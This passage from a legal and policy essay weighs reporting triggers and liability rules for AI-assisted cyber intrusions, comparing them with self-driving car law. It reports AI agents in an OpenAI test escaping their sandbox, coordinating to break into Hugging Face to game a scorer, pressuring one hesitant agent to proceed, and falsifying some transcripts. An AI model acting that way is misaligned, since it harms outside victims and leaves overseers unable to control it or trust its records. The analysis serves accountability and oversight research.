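| Level 4 or higher, on a scale copied from driving | Unclear | Probably not | Perhaps for the break-in | Perhaps |
| No person approved entry | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
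| The operator lost control | No | No | No sign of it | Yes, but some dispute the term |
| Theft of data or damage | Yes, for a handful of targets | Yes, although the authorities denied it | Unproven | Probably |

The percentage threshold covers the most cases, but mainly because so many operations would exceed 80 percent. An AI agent testing a hospital's billing system with the hospital's permission could easily perform 95 percent of the actions. Unless the law excluded authorised work, a firm that ran 200 such tests a month would have to file 200 reports, even though no attack had occurred. Raising the threshold to 85 percent would exclude the Mexican breach, in which millions of identities were stolen, because the attacker wrote slightly too many prompts for the AI's share to reach 85 percent.

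The level is the hardest part to apply. GTG-1002's scaffold waited for a person's permission before a break-in, and the driving scale has no level for that. exploit_agent's framework could find a flaw and launch an exploit on its own, but Google has not established what ran the later stages. OpenAI's agents did not need a person to take over, which resembles Level 4, but they lacked the safe stop that Level 4 requires. If engineers with full access to a car sometimes report its level wrongly, a company that can see only its own part of an intrusion will do worse.

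A trigger of "no approval before entry" has the advantage of depending on one important decision. It would cover exploit_agent and the Hugging Face breach but exclude GTG-1002 and probably the Mexican breach, the two cases in which investigators have the best evidence of deliberate theft by AI-assisted attackers. An operator or deploying company could also easily avoid it by adding a click before each break-in. If the trigger covered ordinary malware too, it would produce many needless reports, because worms have been entering computers without a person approving each one since 1988.

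The term "loss of control" fits only the Hugging Face breach. A criminal whose agent does exactly what he wants has not lost control of it. Even for that breach, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that she attributed the breach to a badly specified reward, on a task that people had set and with access that people had given. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents seemed to be looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, which is consistent with her view.

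The dispute matters less if the trigger is more specific. A law could require a report when an agent enters a system that its operator had not authorised it to enter. Khlaaf and her opponents could agree that this happened at Hugging Face while disagreeing about why. A developer can check whether it happened by comparing the agent's actions with the limits of the test, but would first have to write those limits down clearly.

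A trigger based on harm alone would cover GTG-1002 and the Mexican breach however much their operators did. The main difficulty is where to set the floor. If any theft of data counts, organisations will report thousands of minor break-ins. SB 53's $1 billion floor would probably exclude all four cases. The Mexican breach comes closest, because its 195 million records would be worth nearly $1 billion at about $5 each. But the agencies still had their data after the attacker copied it, and a court might not treat that as a loss of property. A harm trigger would also miss exploit_agent, which has no proven victim, even though Google thought the framework warranted a public warning.

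### What companies know at the deadline

The Hugging Face breach gives a good picture of how slowly the facts emerge. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later. If a reporting clock had started with Hugging Face's announcement, the deadlines would have fallen like this:

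| Date | What the companies had disclosed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | An intrusion by an agent, with no known operator | 72 hours |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models carried it out during a test | Five days |
| 31 July | The agents had also entered other companies' accounts | 15 days |
| 26 August | Warning signs in the weeks before the breach | None, 41 days after the announcement |

In practice, each company's deadlines would run from when it discovered the incident, so Hugging Face's would have been earlier and OpenAI's possibly later. Still, at 72 hours, Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion with confidence, but it could not have answered any question about the operator. It didn't know whether a criminal was approving each step or a researcher had left a test running overnight.

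Even OpenAI, which had its own logs and staff and a strong reason to find out, needed longer to learn the extent of the attack. News reports collected by the AI Incident Database show that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, emerged as a victim on 28 July. The next day, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that outside advisers were still helping it confirm what the models had done and how they had affected others.

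The other cases would have been harder. Anthropic spent ten days tracing GTG-1002's activity after noticing something suspicious, which would fit within California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. For the Mexican breach, the count of prompts and commands came from files that Gambit Security recovered. A victim could not have calculated the 83 percent figure from its own network logs, even with more time. Gambit published its technical report about two months after the attack ended.

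An attacker could also leave false evidence to mislead the victim about whether a person was involved. A victim with three days to decide whether a person had approved the break-in might mistake a pause caused by a lost connection for a sign of human approval. Penalties for wrong answers would then punish an organisation that had just been attacked, but without them a company could choose whichever answer avoided a report.

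### The case for an early warning

Even so, a trigger based on autonomy could let officials learn about a danger before it does serious harm, which is a good argument for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. The contents of OpenAI's technical report list two earlier episodes. In May, agents used Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, they compromised it and caused an outage. They then used a separate flaw in the same program to get out of their test environment.

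A harm trigger would not have required a report in May or early July, because nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed. A duty to report agents that entered systems they were not permitted to enter would probably have covered the July compromise, if Artifactory's internal workings were off limits. An official who received that report could have asked whether the tests were continuing and what else the agents could reach.

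If OpenAI had understood the cause of the outage on 3 July, a 15-day rule would have required a report by 18 July, two days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A 72-hour rule would have required one by 6 July. A short deadline is reasonable here because the developer runs the test and does not need to find an unknown operator.

OpenAI missed some of the signs, which weakens this argument. A duty that starts when a company "discovers" an incident gives little protection against a company that doesn't look for incidents, and may even reward it for not looking. NHTSA's order deals with this better because a carmaker has notice of a crash once it receives information from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, whether or not it has verified the facts. A law on AI tests could similarly start the reporting period when an automatic alert or an employee's message describes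 an escape, even if managers have not accepted that it happened.

Early warnings could also swamp officials, but the number of incidents alleged so far suggests a manageable workload. In a statement about his lawsuit over the breach, California's attorney general called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The figure is an allegation and does not show how serious the other incidents were. But even if each took an analyst two working days to assess, 80 reports would take 160 days, less than one person's working year. By comparison, NHTSA handles thousands of crash reports a year and expects to review most of them in about 15 minutes each.

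The number of reports could be much larger if providers also had to report every attempt by customers to misuse a model. Of the 832 banned accounts in Guru and colleagues' one-year study, 54 had used AI to move through a victim's network. Limiting the duty to cases where someone apparently entered a real system would make the number of reports more manageable, though it would probably be more than 54, because an intruder can do harm without moving beyond the first machine.

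Reports about autonomy also have a scientific use. The Institute for Law & AI argues that observing real incidents can help settle disagreements about a technology that developers understand far better than governments do. This is a reason to record human involvement in as many incidents as possible, rather than to use it to decide which incidents must be reported. If only the autonomous incidents were reported, officials could not compare them with the rest.

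### Access as the trigger, involvement as a field

The alternative is to require a report when unauthorized access to a system has more than trivial effects. The report would then include a question about human involvement. A victim can often establish access from its own logs, and it would not have to know whether the intruder was a person, an agent or both. GTG-1002's successful intrusions, the Mexican breach and the Hugging Face breach would all qualify, and nobody could avoid the duty to report by adding an approval screen.

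NHTSA's order makes recent use of the system a condition for reporting, but it also includes "engagement status" as a field that companies must update if they learn something new. A company that lacks information at the deadline has to explain why, give what it has and complete the report later.

For intrusions, the field could use the same rows as the decision record. The company would state who chose the target, who approved the entry and so on, with evidence for each answer, and could write "unknown" in any row. Hugging Face might have written "unknown" in almost every row of its first report. OpenAI could later have reported that people chose the test but that nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the entry.

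Companies might leave rows marked "unknown" indefinitely to save effort or avoid blame. To discourage this, regulators could require a reason for each unknown row and an update after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. They could also compare reports about the same incident. For example, if a provider left the approval row blank but the deploying company's logs recorded every approval, the provider would have to explain the omission.

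An access trigger would still not cover exploit_agent, at least until someone connected it to a victim. Google was neither the operator nor a known victim when it found the server, and some of the models ran locally, without a provider. A voluntary reporting channel may be the best answer. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and officials could accept researchers' reports about dangerous tools without requiring every security company to send them.

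### Separate duties for victims and providers

A victim and a model provider see such different parts of an intrusion that one duty won't suit both. The victim usually learns first that somebody got in. The provider may learn first that a person was directing the attack, or that its own agent was. A sensible division would be:

| Who reports | When the duty begins | What it can add about human involvement |
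|---|---|---|
| Victim | It reasonably believes that someone entered its systems and did more than trivial harm | Times, routes and actions, but rarely the operator's decisions |
| Model provider | It has good reason to believe that its model took part in an unauthorised entry | Prompts, tool calls and any approvals that passed through its service |
| Company that runs the agent | The same | What the approver saw and how he answered |
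| Developer testing its own agent | The agent enters any system outside the permitted test, even without harm | The limits of the test and who was watching |

The last duty does depend on autonomy in a limited sense, because it applies when an agent goes further than people allowed. It is practical because the same company sets the limits and keeps the logs. If lawmakers had added a requirement to notify victims, OpenAI would have had to tell the other affected companies sooner, and they could have changed their passwords without waiting for a full explanation.

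Requiring providers to report would help when victims do not know about a breach or admit to it. Mexican authorities denied the attack on their agencies, so a rule that relied on victims might have produced no report. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have reported suspicious use of their own models, although each would have seen only part of the activity. A provider should be able to report a reasonable suspicion, as the EU code allows, because it usually cannot confirm what happened on a victim's network.

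Two reports about one intrusion can both be useful. NHTSA used to receive separate reports from carmakers, software developers and fleet operators about the same crash, and found that the duplicates had little value and sometimes caused confusion. It now accepts one report unless another company has materially different information. The provider and the victim of a cyber intrusion will nearly always have materially different information. In the dental chain example, the chain could report a theft of patients' records at 02:14, and the software company could report that someone clicked "allow" at 02:13 after nine seconds. An official who received only one of those reports could not connect the theft to a person's probable approval.

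## Human involvement as a test for liability

An official who receives an incomplete report can wait for an update, but a court deciding who pays for an intrusion or goes to prison for it eventually has to rule on the evidence it has. Legislators have already faced this problem with automated cars. Their laws mostly assign duties to particular people and companies in advance, so after a crash a court can ask whether each of them did what the law required, even if nobody knows how much of the driving the car did.

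### Who answers for an automated car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a car as self-driving only if the government has authorised it, and does not use the SAE levels. To qualify, the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or the road around it so that they can intervene immediately. Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes responsibility for how the car drives and must show that it has the money and competence to do so.

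While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge her with speeding or dangerous driving for the way the car drives. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

The company does not simply take her place as the driver. If the car runs a red light, there may be no offender, only a company that has to satisfy a regulator that can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. Injured people do not have to wait for the regulator, because under an Act of 2018 the car's insurer compensates them and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has said it aims to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so the immunity remains largely untested.

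Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who switches on a highly automated function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even if she is not steering. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must take over without delay if the car prompts her to or if obvious circumstances require it. The car must record the time and place of each handover, which gives a court good evidence of whether the driver or the system was in control.

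For driverless vehicles, a 2021 amendment created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can oversee a vehicle remotely without watching it constantly. If the vehicle gets stuck, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. This is an approval point where the law sets a minimum for the information provided. The three-line summary in the dental chain example would probably not have met that minimum. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that someone does the supervisor's job. The keeper is also liable to injured people even if it did nothing wrong.

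Both countries reserve these arrangements for vehicles that an authority has approved. Suppose an engineer in Leeds installs his own software in his car, and it drives as well as any Level 4 system. If he falls asleep and the car hits someone, he has no immunity, because no authority has tested the car and no company has accepted responsibility for it. The level only describes what his software does, so reaching Level 4 does not make anyone else responsible for the crash.

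A man who builds an agent to rob dental chains is in the same position as the engineer. He could truthfully call the agent Level 4 without shifting any responsibility to anyone else.

### Shared fault in Benavides v. Tesla

Giving one person a duty to supervise does not necessarily excuse everyone else. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so McGee had to supervise it all the time.

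A federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible in August 2025, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). McGee would have borne all the blame if the level alone had settled the case. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

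The plaintiffs' case on appeal helps explain the split. They argue that the jury heard enough evidence that defects in the car contributed to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On this theory, Tesla was at fault before the crash, when it designed and described a product that depended on people paying attention. McGee's inattention was part of the danger Tesla should have guarded against, so it could not be a complete defence.

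The verdict is not final. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the federal appeals court for the region to overturn it, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. A full reversal would make the case a much weaker precedent for sharing fault, but the court could also rule on a narrower issue, such as the size of the award.

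A company that sells a hacking agent and tells its customers to supervise it at all times has done roughly what Tesla did with Autopilot. Its terms of service make supervision the customer's duty, but a court could still ask whether the approval screen showed the customer enough to supervise the agent, and whether the company's advertising implied that supervision was hardly necessary.

### Attackers who delegate

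Criminal liability depends mainly on what the operator intended. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and thereby obtains information from it. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Its provisions on damage distinguish people who meant to cause it from those who were reckless.

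The student who released the Morris worm in 1988 was one of the first people convicted under the Act, even though the program chose which machines to enter. He argued on appeal that he had not meant to harm the machines. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute, as then worded, required proof that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

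The man in the dental chain example has a much weaker defence than the student did. He told his agent to take patients' records, which he knew he had no permission to see. It should make little difference that he did not know which chain the agent would pick. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the intent "need not be directed at" any particular computer. When someone wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself, a separate American statute treats him as having done it.

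Delegating work to AI agents can rule out some charges. A conspiracy needs at least two people, so a hacker who works with ten agents and no human partner has probably not conspired with anyone. Delegation can also remove guilt altogether if the operator never wanted unauthorized access. Suppose a market researcher asks an agent to collect the prices that dental chains charge, and the agent guesses a password to reach an internal price list. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that she intended a break-in, because she wanted public information.

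Her position would be worse if the agent had told her about the password and she had replied "continue". It would be less clear if she had turned off the agent's warnings because she suspected what they would contain. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts can treat such a person as if she knew. A 2011 Supreme Court decision requires that she believed the fact was very probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough. The doctrine also substitutes for knowledge more easily than for intention, and the hacking statute requires the access to be intentional.

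None of this depends on the AI's share of the actions. The researcher and the man could have used the same agent with the same settings, and it could have done 98 percent of the work for each. A decision record would be more useful to a prosecutor than that percentage, mainly because it has rows for the objective and the target and a column for what the person knew.

### Negligence by developers and deployers

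A developer whose model helps with a break-in usually has no criminal intent. The victim can try to sue the developer, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't allow civil claims under the Act for negligent software design, so the victim would have to rely on other law, usually ordinary negligence law. The victim would then have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm for which courts award compensation.

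Foreseeability matters at several of these steps. A company is normally not liable for a harm that no reasonable person would have expected. A criminal's deliberate act may also break the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the victim's loss, but usually not if the risk of that kind of crime was the reason the company had to take care. Each public account of an AI-assisted intrusion therefore makes it harder for a developer to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

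American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the harm that the precaution would be expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by its size, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the software company in the dental chain example has 1,000 customers a year. It could check that each customer has written permission from the target, which would cost $200 per customer, or $200,000 a year. Without the checks, two customers a year carry out attacks that each cause $500,000 of harm, and the checks would stop one of these attacks. The company would be spending $200,000 to prevent $500,000 of harm, so leaving out the checks would be negligent.

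The formula has no term for human involvement. An agent's autonomy may change the inputs, for example by letting a novice attack more victims in a night. If autonomy makes an attack more likely, the company has to take more care and cannot use that autonomy as an excuse.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred some defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, which Assembly Bill 316 added to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

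The law removes only one defence, so a developer could not argue, "the agent did it, so we are not responsible." It does not make anyone liable, and a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants may also still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, a developer could argue that no careful company would have expected an agent to find that particular flaw. In practice, this argument might rely on much of the same evidence as the barred defence.

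### Product liability

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover compensation, often without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of defective design to proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but this early ruling did not decide whether the app was defective.

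The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges may consider a product's ability to keep learning and whether it met cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The manufacturer's liability stays the same even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

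The directive would help little in most of the intrusions that have involved AI agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. The dental chain is a company, so it can't claim. Copying its patients' records didn't destroy or corrupt them, so the patients could claim only if they suffered something like a medically recognised psychological injury.

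The rules on evidence may matter more. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that keeps no record of its agent's actions could therefore be worse off than one whose records are embarrassing, although a court can only order it to disclose evidence it has.

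### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of these rules, because nobody at OpenAI ordered it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, the company switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

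Many agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the breach. The agents began exchanging messages through the package store Artifactory and found a way to reach the internet, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

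METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that they mostly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the secret answers but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

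In some of the recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. In one case, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. An investigator who saw only a request, a pause and an approval could easily have concluded that a person was involved.

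People did make decisions that affected the breach, before and during it:

| Date in 2026 | What people decided | What someone at OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | To run them without the usual filters | The tests rewarded breaking into software |
| Late May | Nothing that OpenAI describes | A team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
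| 27 June | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network |
| 5 to 7 July | To take Artifactory offline, fix some of its flaws and resume the tests | Agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory |
| 19 to 20 July | To stop the tests | Agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and probably Hugging Face |

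The entry for 27 June is probably the most damaging for OpenAI. A monitoring tool had raised an alert, and the people who investigated it had connected the activity to the test. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. That may explain the decision to resume testing, but it may not help much in court, because American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, even if they fail to pass it on.

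OpenAI can reply that the trouble staff saw in June was inside its own network, and that the agents later escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. This argument is reasonable for the particular route but weaker for the kind of harm, because agents had already reached the internet in May. OpenAI's own report also concludes that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the breach as unsafe, so the company already had a suitable precaution.

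These facts are not equally well supported. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, so their findings about the agents are fairly independent. However, OpenAI could redact the report, and the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the material. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of what people decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how that account reads.

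Even the transcripts are imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications were small, but a court could not assume that an agent's log is accurate just because no person had edited it.

### The lawsuits over the breach

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 on two claims, neither of which depends on anyone having ordered its AI agents to enter other people's systems. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by letting its agents enter those systems and by misleading the public about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's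 testing is a public nuisance, an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

No court has ruled on any of it. Some of the allegations have support in OpenAI's or METR's reports, while others do not yet have any:

| California's allegation | Other evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face | METR found the same |
| OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | OpenAI agrees that it reduced safeguards and that controls failed, but not that it broke the law |
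| The breach was "entirely foreseeable" | OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times but had disclosed only 27 cases | The state attributes the higher figure to OpenAI itself. It does not mean 80 successful attacks |
| OpenAI misled the public | Disputed |

According to OpenAI's own report, the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that the details matched its own investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, incorrectly writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The correction matters for liability because a company that found the link itself can argue that its monitoring worked, although late.

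The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If this is accurate, it is in one respect better evidence of negligence than the July breach, because OpenAI had by then publicly called that breach a warning.

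OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If every major laboratory knew of the problem, it was easier to foresee, which weakens his argument. Common practice also doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. In a well-known American case from 1932, the owners of two tugs were liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried them.

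California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the profits from any unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. If the penalties were only $400,000, the court order would matter much more to OpenAI.

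An earlier lawsuit relies directly on AB 316. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's anti-hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The group faces two difficulties that AB 316 does not remove. As far as the group knows, nobody has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Its claimed injury is the staff time it spent briefing people about the breach, and a court may doubt that this is a harm the AI caused "to the plaintiff", as AB 316 requires.

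The anti-hacking law also requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, after it was over. LASST could argue that the agents' reasoning showed awareness that they had no permission, but the law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees know, and an agent is not an employee. In a 2020 case about trades between two computer programs, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software, and noted that the programs followed fixed rules. That approach would help OpenAI, whose staff did not plan the attack, but it may not suit software that works out its own plans.

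### When a state is responsible

Governments carry out some cyber operations, and international law has its own rules for deciding whose acts count as a state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001 in its Articles on State Responsibility. International courts treat many of the Articles as existing law, although the Articles are not a treaty.

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army or intelligence service, is the conduct of the state. An AI agent's autonomy hardly affects this. If an intelligence officer deploys an agent that chooses its own victim, the officer has still carried out an operation for the state. Article 7 adds that a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official role, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It would be odd if a state were responsible for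 a disobedient officer but not for a tool that did something its officer had not expected.

The response to NotPetya is good evidence that governments already assign responsibility for malware that spreads on its own. In 2018, several governments, including those of Britain and the United States, attributed the worm to Russia's military, although it had spread without anyone approving each step. These were political statements, not court judgments, but none of the governments treated the worm's automatic spread as a reason to doubt the attribution.

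Autonomy matters more if the state works through private hackers. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if he acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the particular operation. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, it held that American money, training, weapons and help with planning were not enough to make the United States responsible for everything the Contra rebels did. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but in 2007 the Court rejected that test for state responsibility.

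GTG-1002 could fall under either Article. Anthropic called the group state-sponsored, but that does not establish whether its members were officials or contractors. If they were officials, the state would be responsible for the intrusions no matter which decisions they left to Claude. If they were contractors, someone would have to show that the state had given them instructions or controlled the campaign.

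Suppose a ministry gives a contractor a list of 30 companies to break into, and the contractor's AI agent also breaks into a hospital that shares a supplier with one of them. The ministry's instructions cover the companies. The ministry is responsible for the hospital break-in only if breaking into the hospital was part of carrying out those instructions, or if the ministry controlled the operation closely enough to be responsible even for steps it had not ordered. If a person had chosen the hospital, investigators could compare that person's reason with the instructions, but with an agent they may have only a log of attempts, one of which worked.

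A state could try to exploit this gap by giving hackers a capable agent and letting them, or the agent, choose the victims. Under the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, supplying the agent would probably not be enough to attribute the operation to the state. That could change if the state had built its own target list or selection rules into the scaffold, because it would then be directing the operation through the software. Investigators would need to examine the scaffold to find out whether it had done so.

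A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. A state that fails to stop attacks from its territory may breach a duty of its own even if the attackers are private, as the International Court of Justice held in 1949 in a case about mines in Albanian waters. How far this duty extends to computer networks is disputed.

### What each rule rewards

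Any liability rule that refers to human involvement gives people a reason to change how involved they are. Two versions cause trouble because both make a company less likely to be liable if nobody is watching the AI. A low-involvement exemption frees a company from liability if no person took part in the harmful act. A high-involvement test makes a company liable once one of its staff approves an action or intervenes.

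Suppose a security firm runs an agent that has a 5 percent chance of escaping its limits and doing $2 million of harm. Paying someone to watch it costs $30,000 and reduces the chance to 1 percent. Without a watcher, the expected harm is $100,000. With one, it is $20,000, or $50,000 including the watcher's pay, so society is better off if the firm hires the watcher. Whether the firm does so depends on the rule:

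| When the firm is liable | Expected cost with a watcher | Expected cost without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only if one of its staff was involved | $50,000 | $0 |
| Whenever its agent does harm | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Only if it failed to take reasonable care | $30,000 | $100,000 |

Under the first rule, the firm saves $50,000 by not watching. Under the other two, watching is cheaper, as long as courts treat a failure to watch as a lack of reasonable care.

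The calculation assumes the firm can pay. If it has only $200,000, it cannot lose more than that. Under the second rule, going without a watcher would then cost it 5 percent of $200,000, or $10,000, while hiring one would cost $32,000. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers charged more for unwatched agents. Britain already makes a car's insurer pay first, which also gets victims their money before anyone has settled who was in control.

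A high-involvement test can also concentrate blame on the person with the least power. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators criticised its safety culture. The driver had a duty to watch the road and failed to do so, so some blame was fair. But the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses cases like this to illustrate what she calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. An employee who clicks "allow" on a screen of server names is in a similar position.

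The opposite worry is that holding companies liable for other people's recklessness goes too far. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) describes a manufacturers' association making this argument in the Tesla appeal. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products, according to *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026). Both groups have a financial interest in the answer. The manufacturers are right that a company cannot prevent every misuse, but a test of reasonable care already allows for that, because it requires only precautions that are worth their cost.

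A reasonable-care standard still leaves some reward for ignorance. OpenAI's monitoring produced the alert of 27 June, and its technical report made the alert public. A laboratory with no monitoring would have had no alert for a plaintiff to quote. LASST's complaint draws heavily on the reports by OpenAI and METR. METR's investigators wrote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their editing choices, though they stood by the report's conclusions.

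Courts have some ways to counter this. American federal rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Legislators could give similar, limited protection to investigations after an incident, while leaving the original logs open to the court. They could also require companies to keep those logs, and let a court infer that any missing record of a decision would have counted against the company.

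Under such a duty, the software company in the dental chain example would gain little by dismissing the analyst who looked at the alert for a minute. If it kept her, a court would ask what the alert had shown her, how many other alerts she had to handle that night and whether she had the authority to suspend the man's account. If it had employed nobody to read the alerts, it would have to explain why it thought renting out hacking agents that way was safe.
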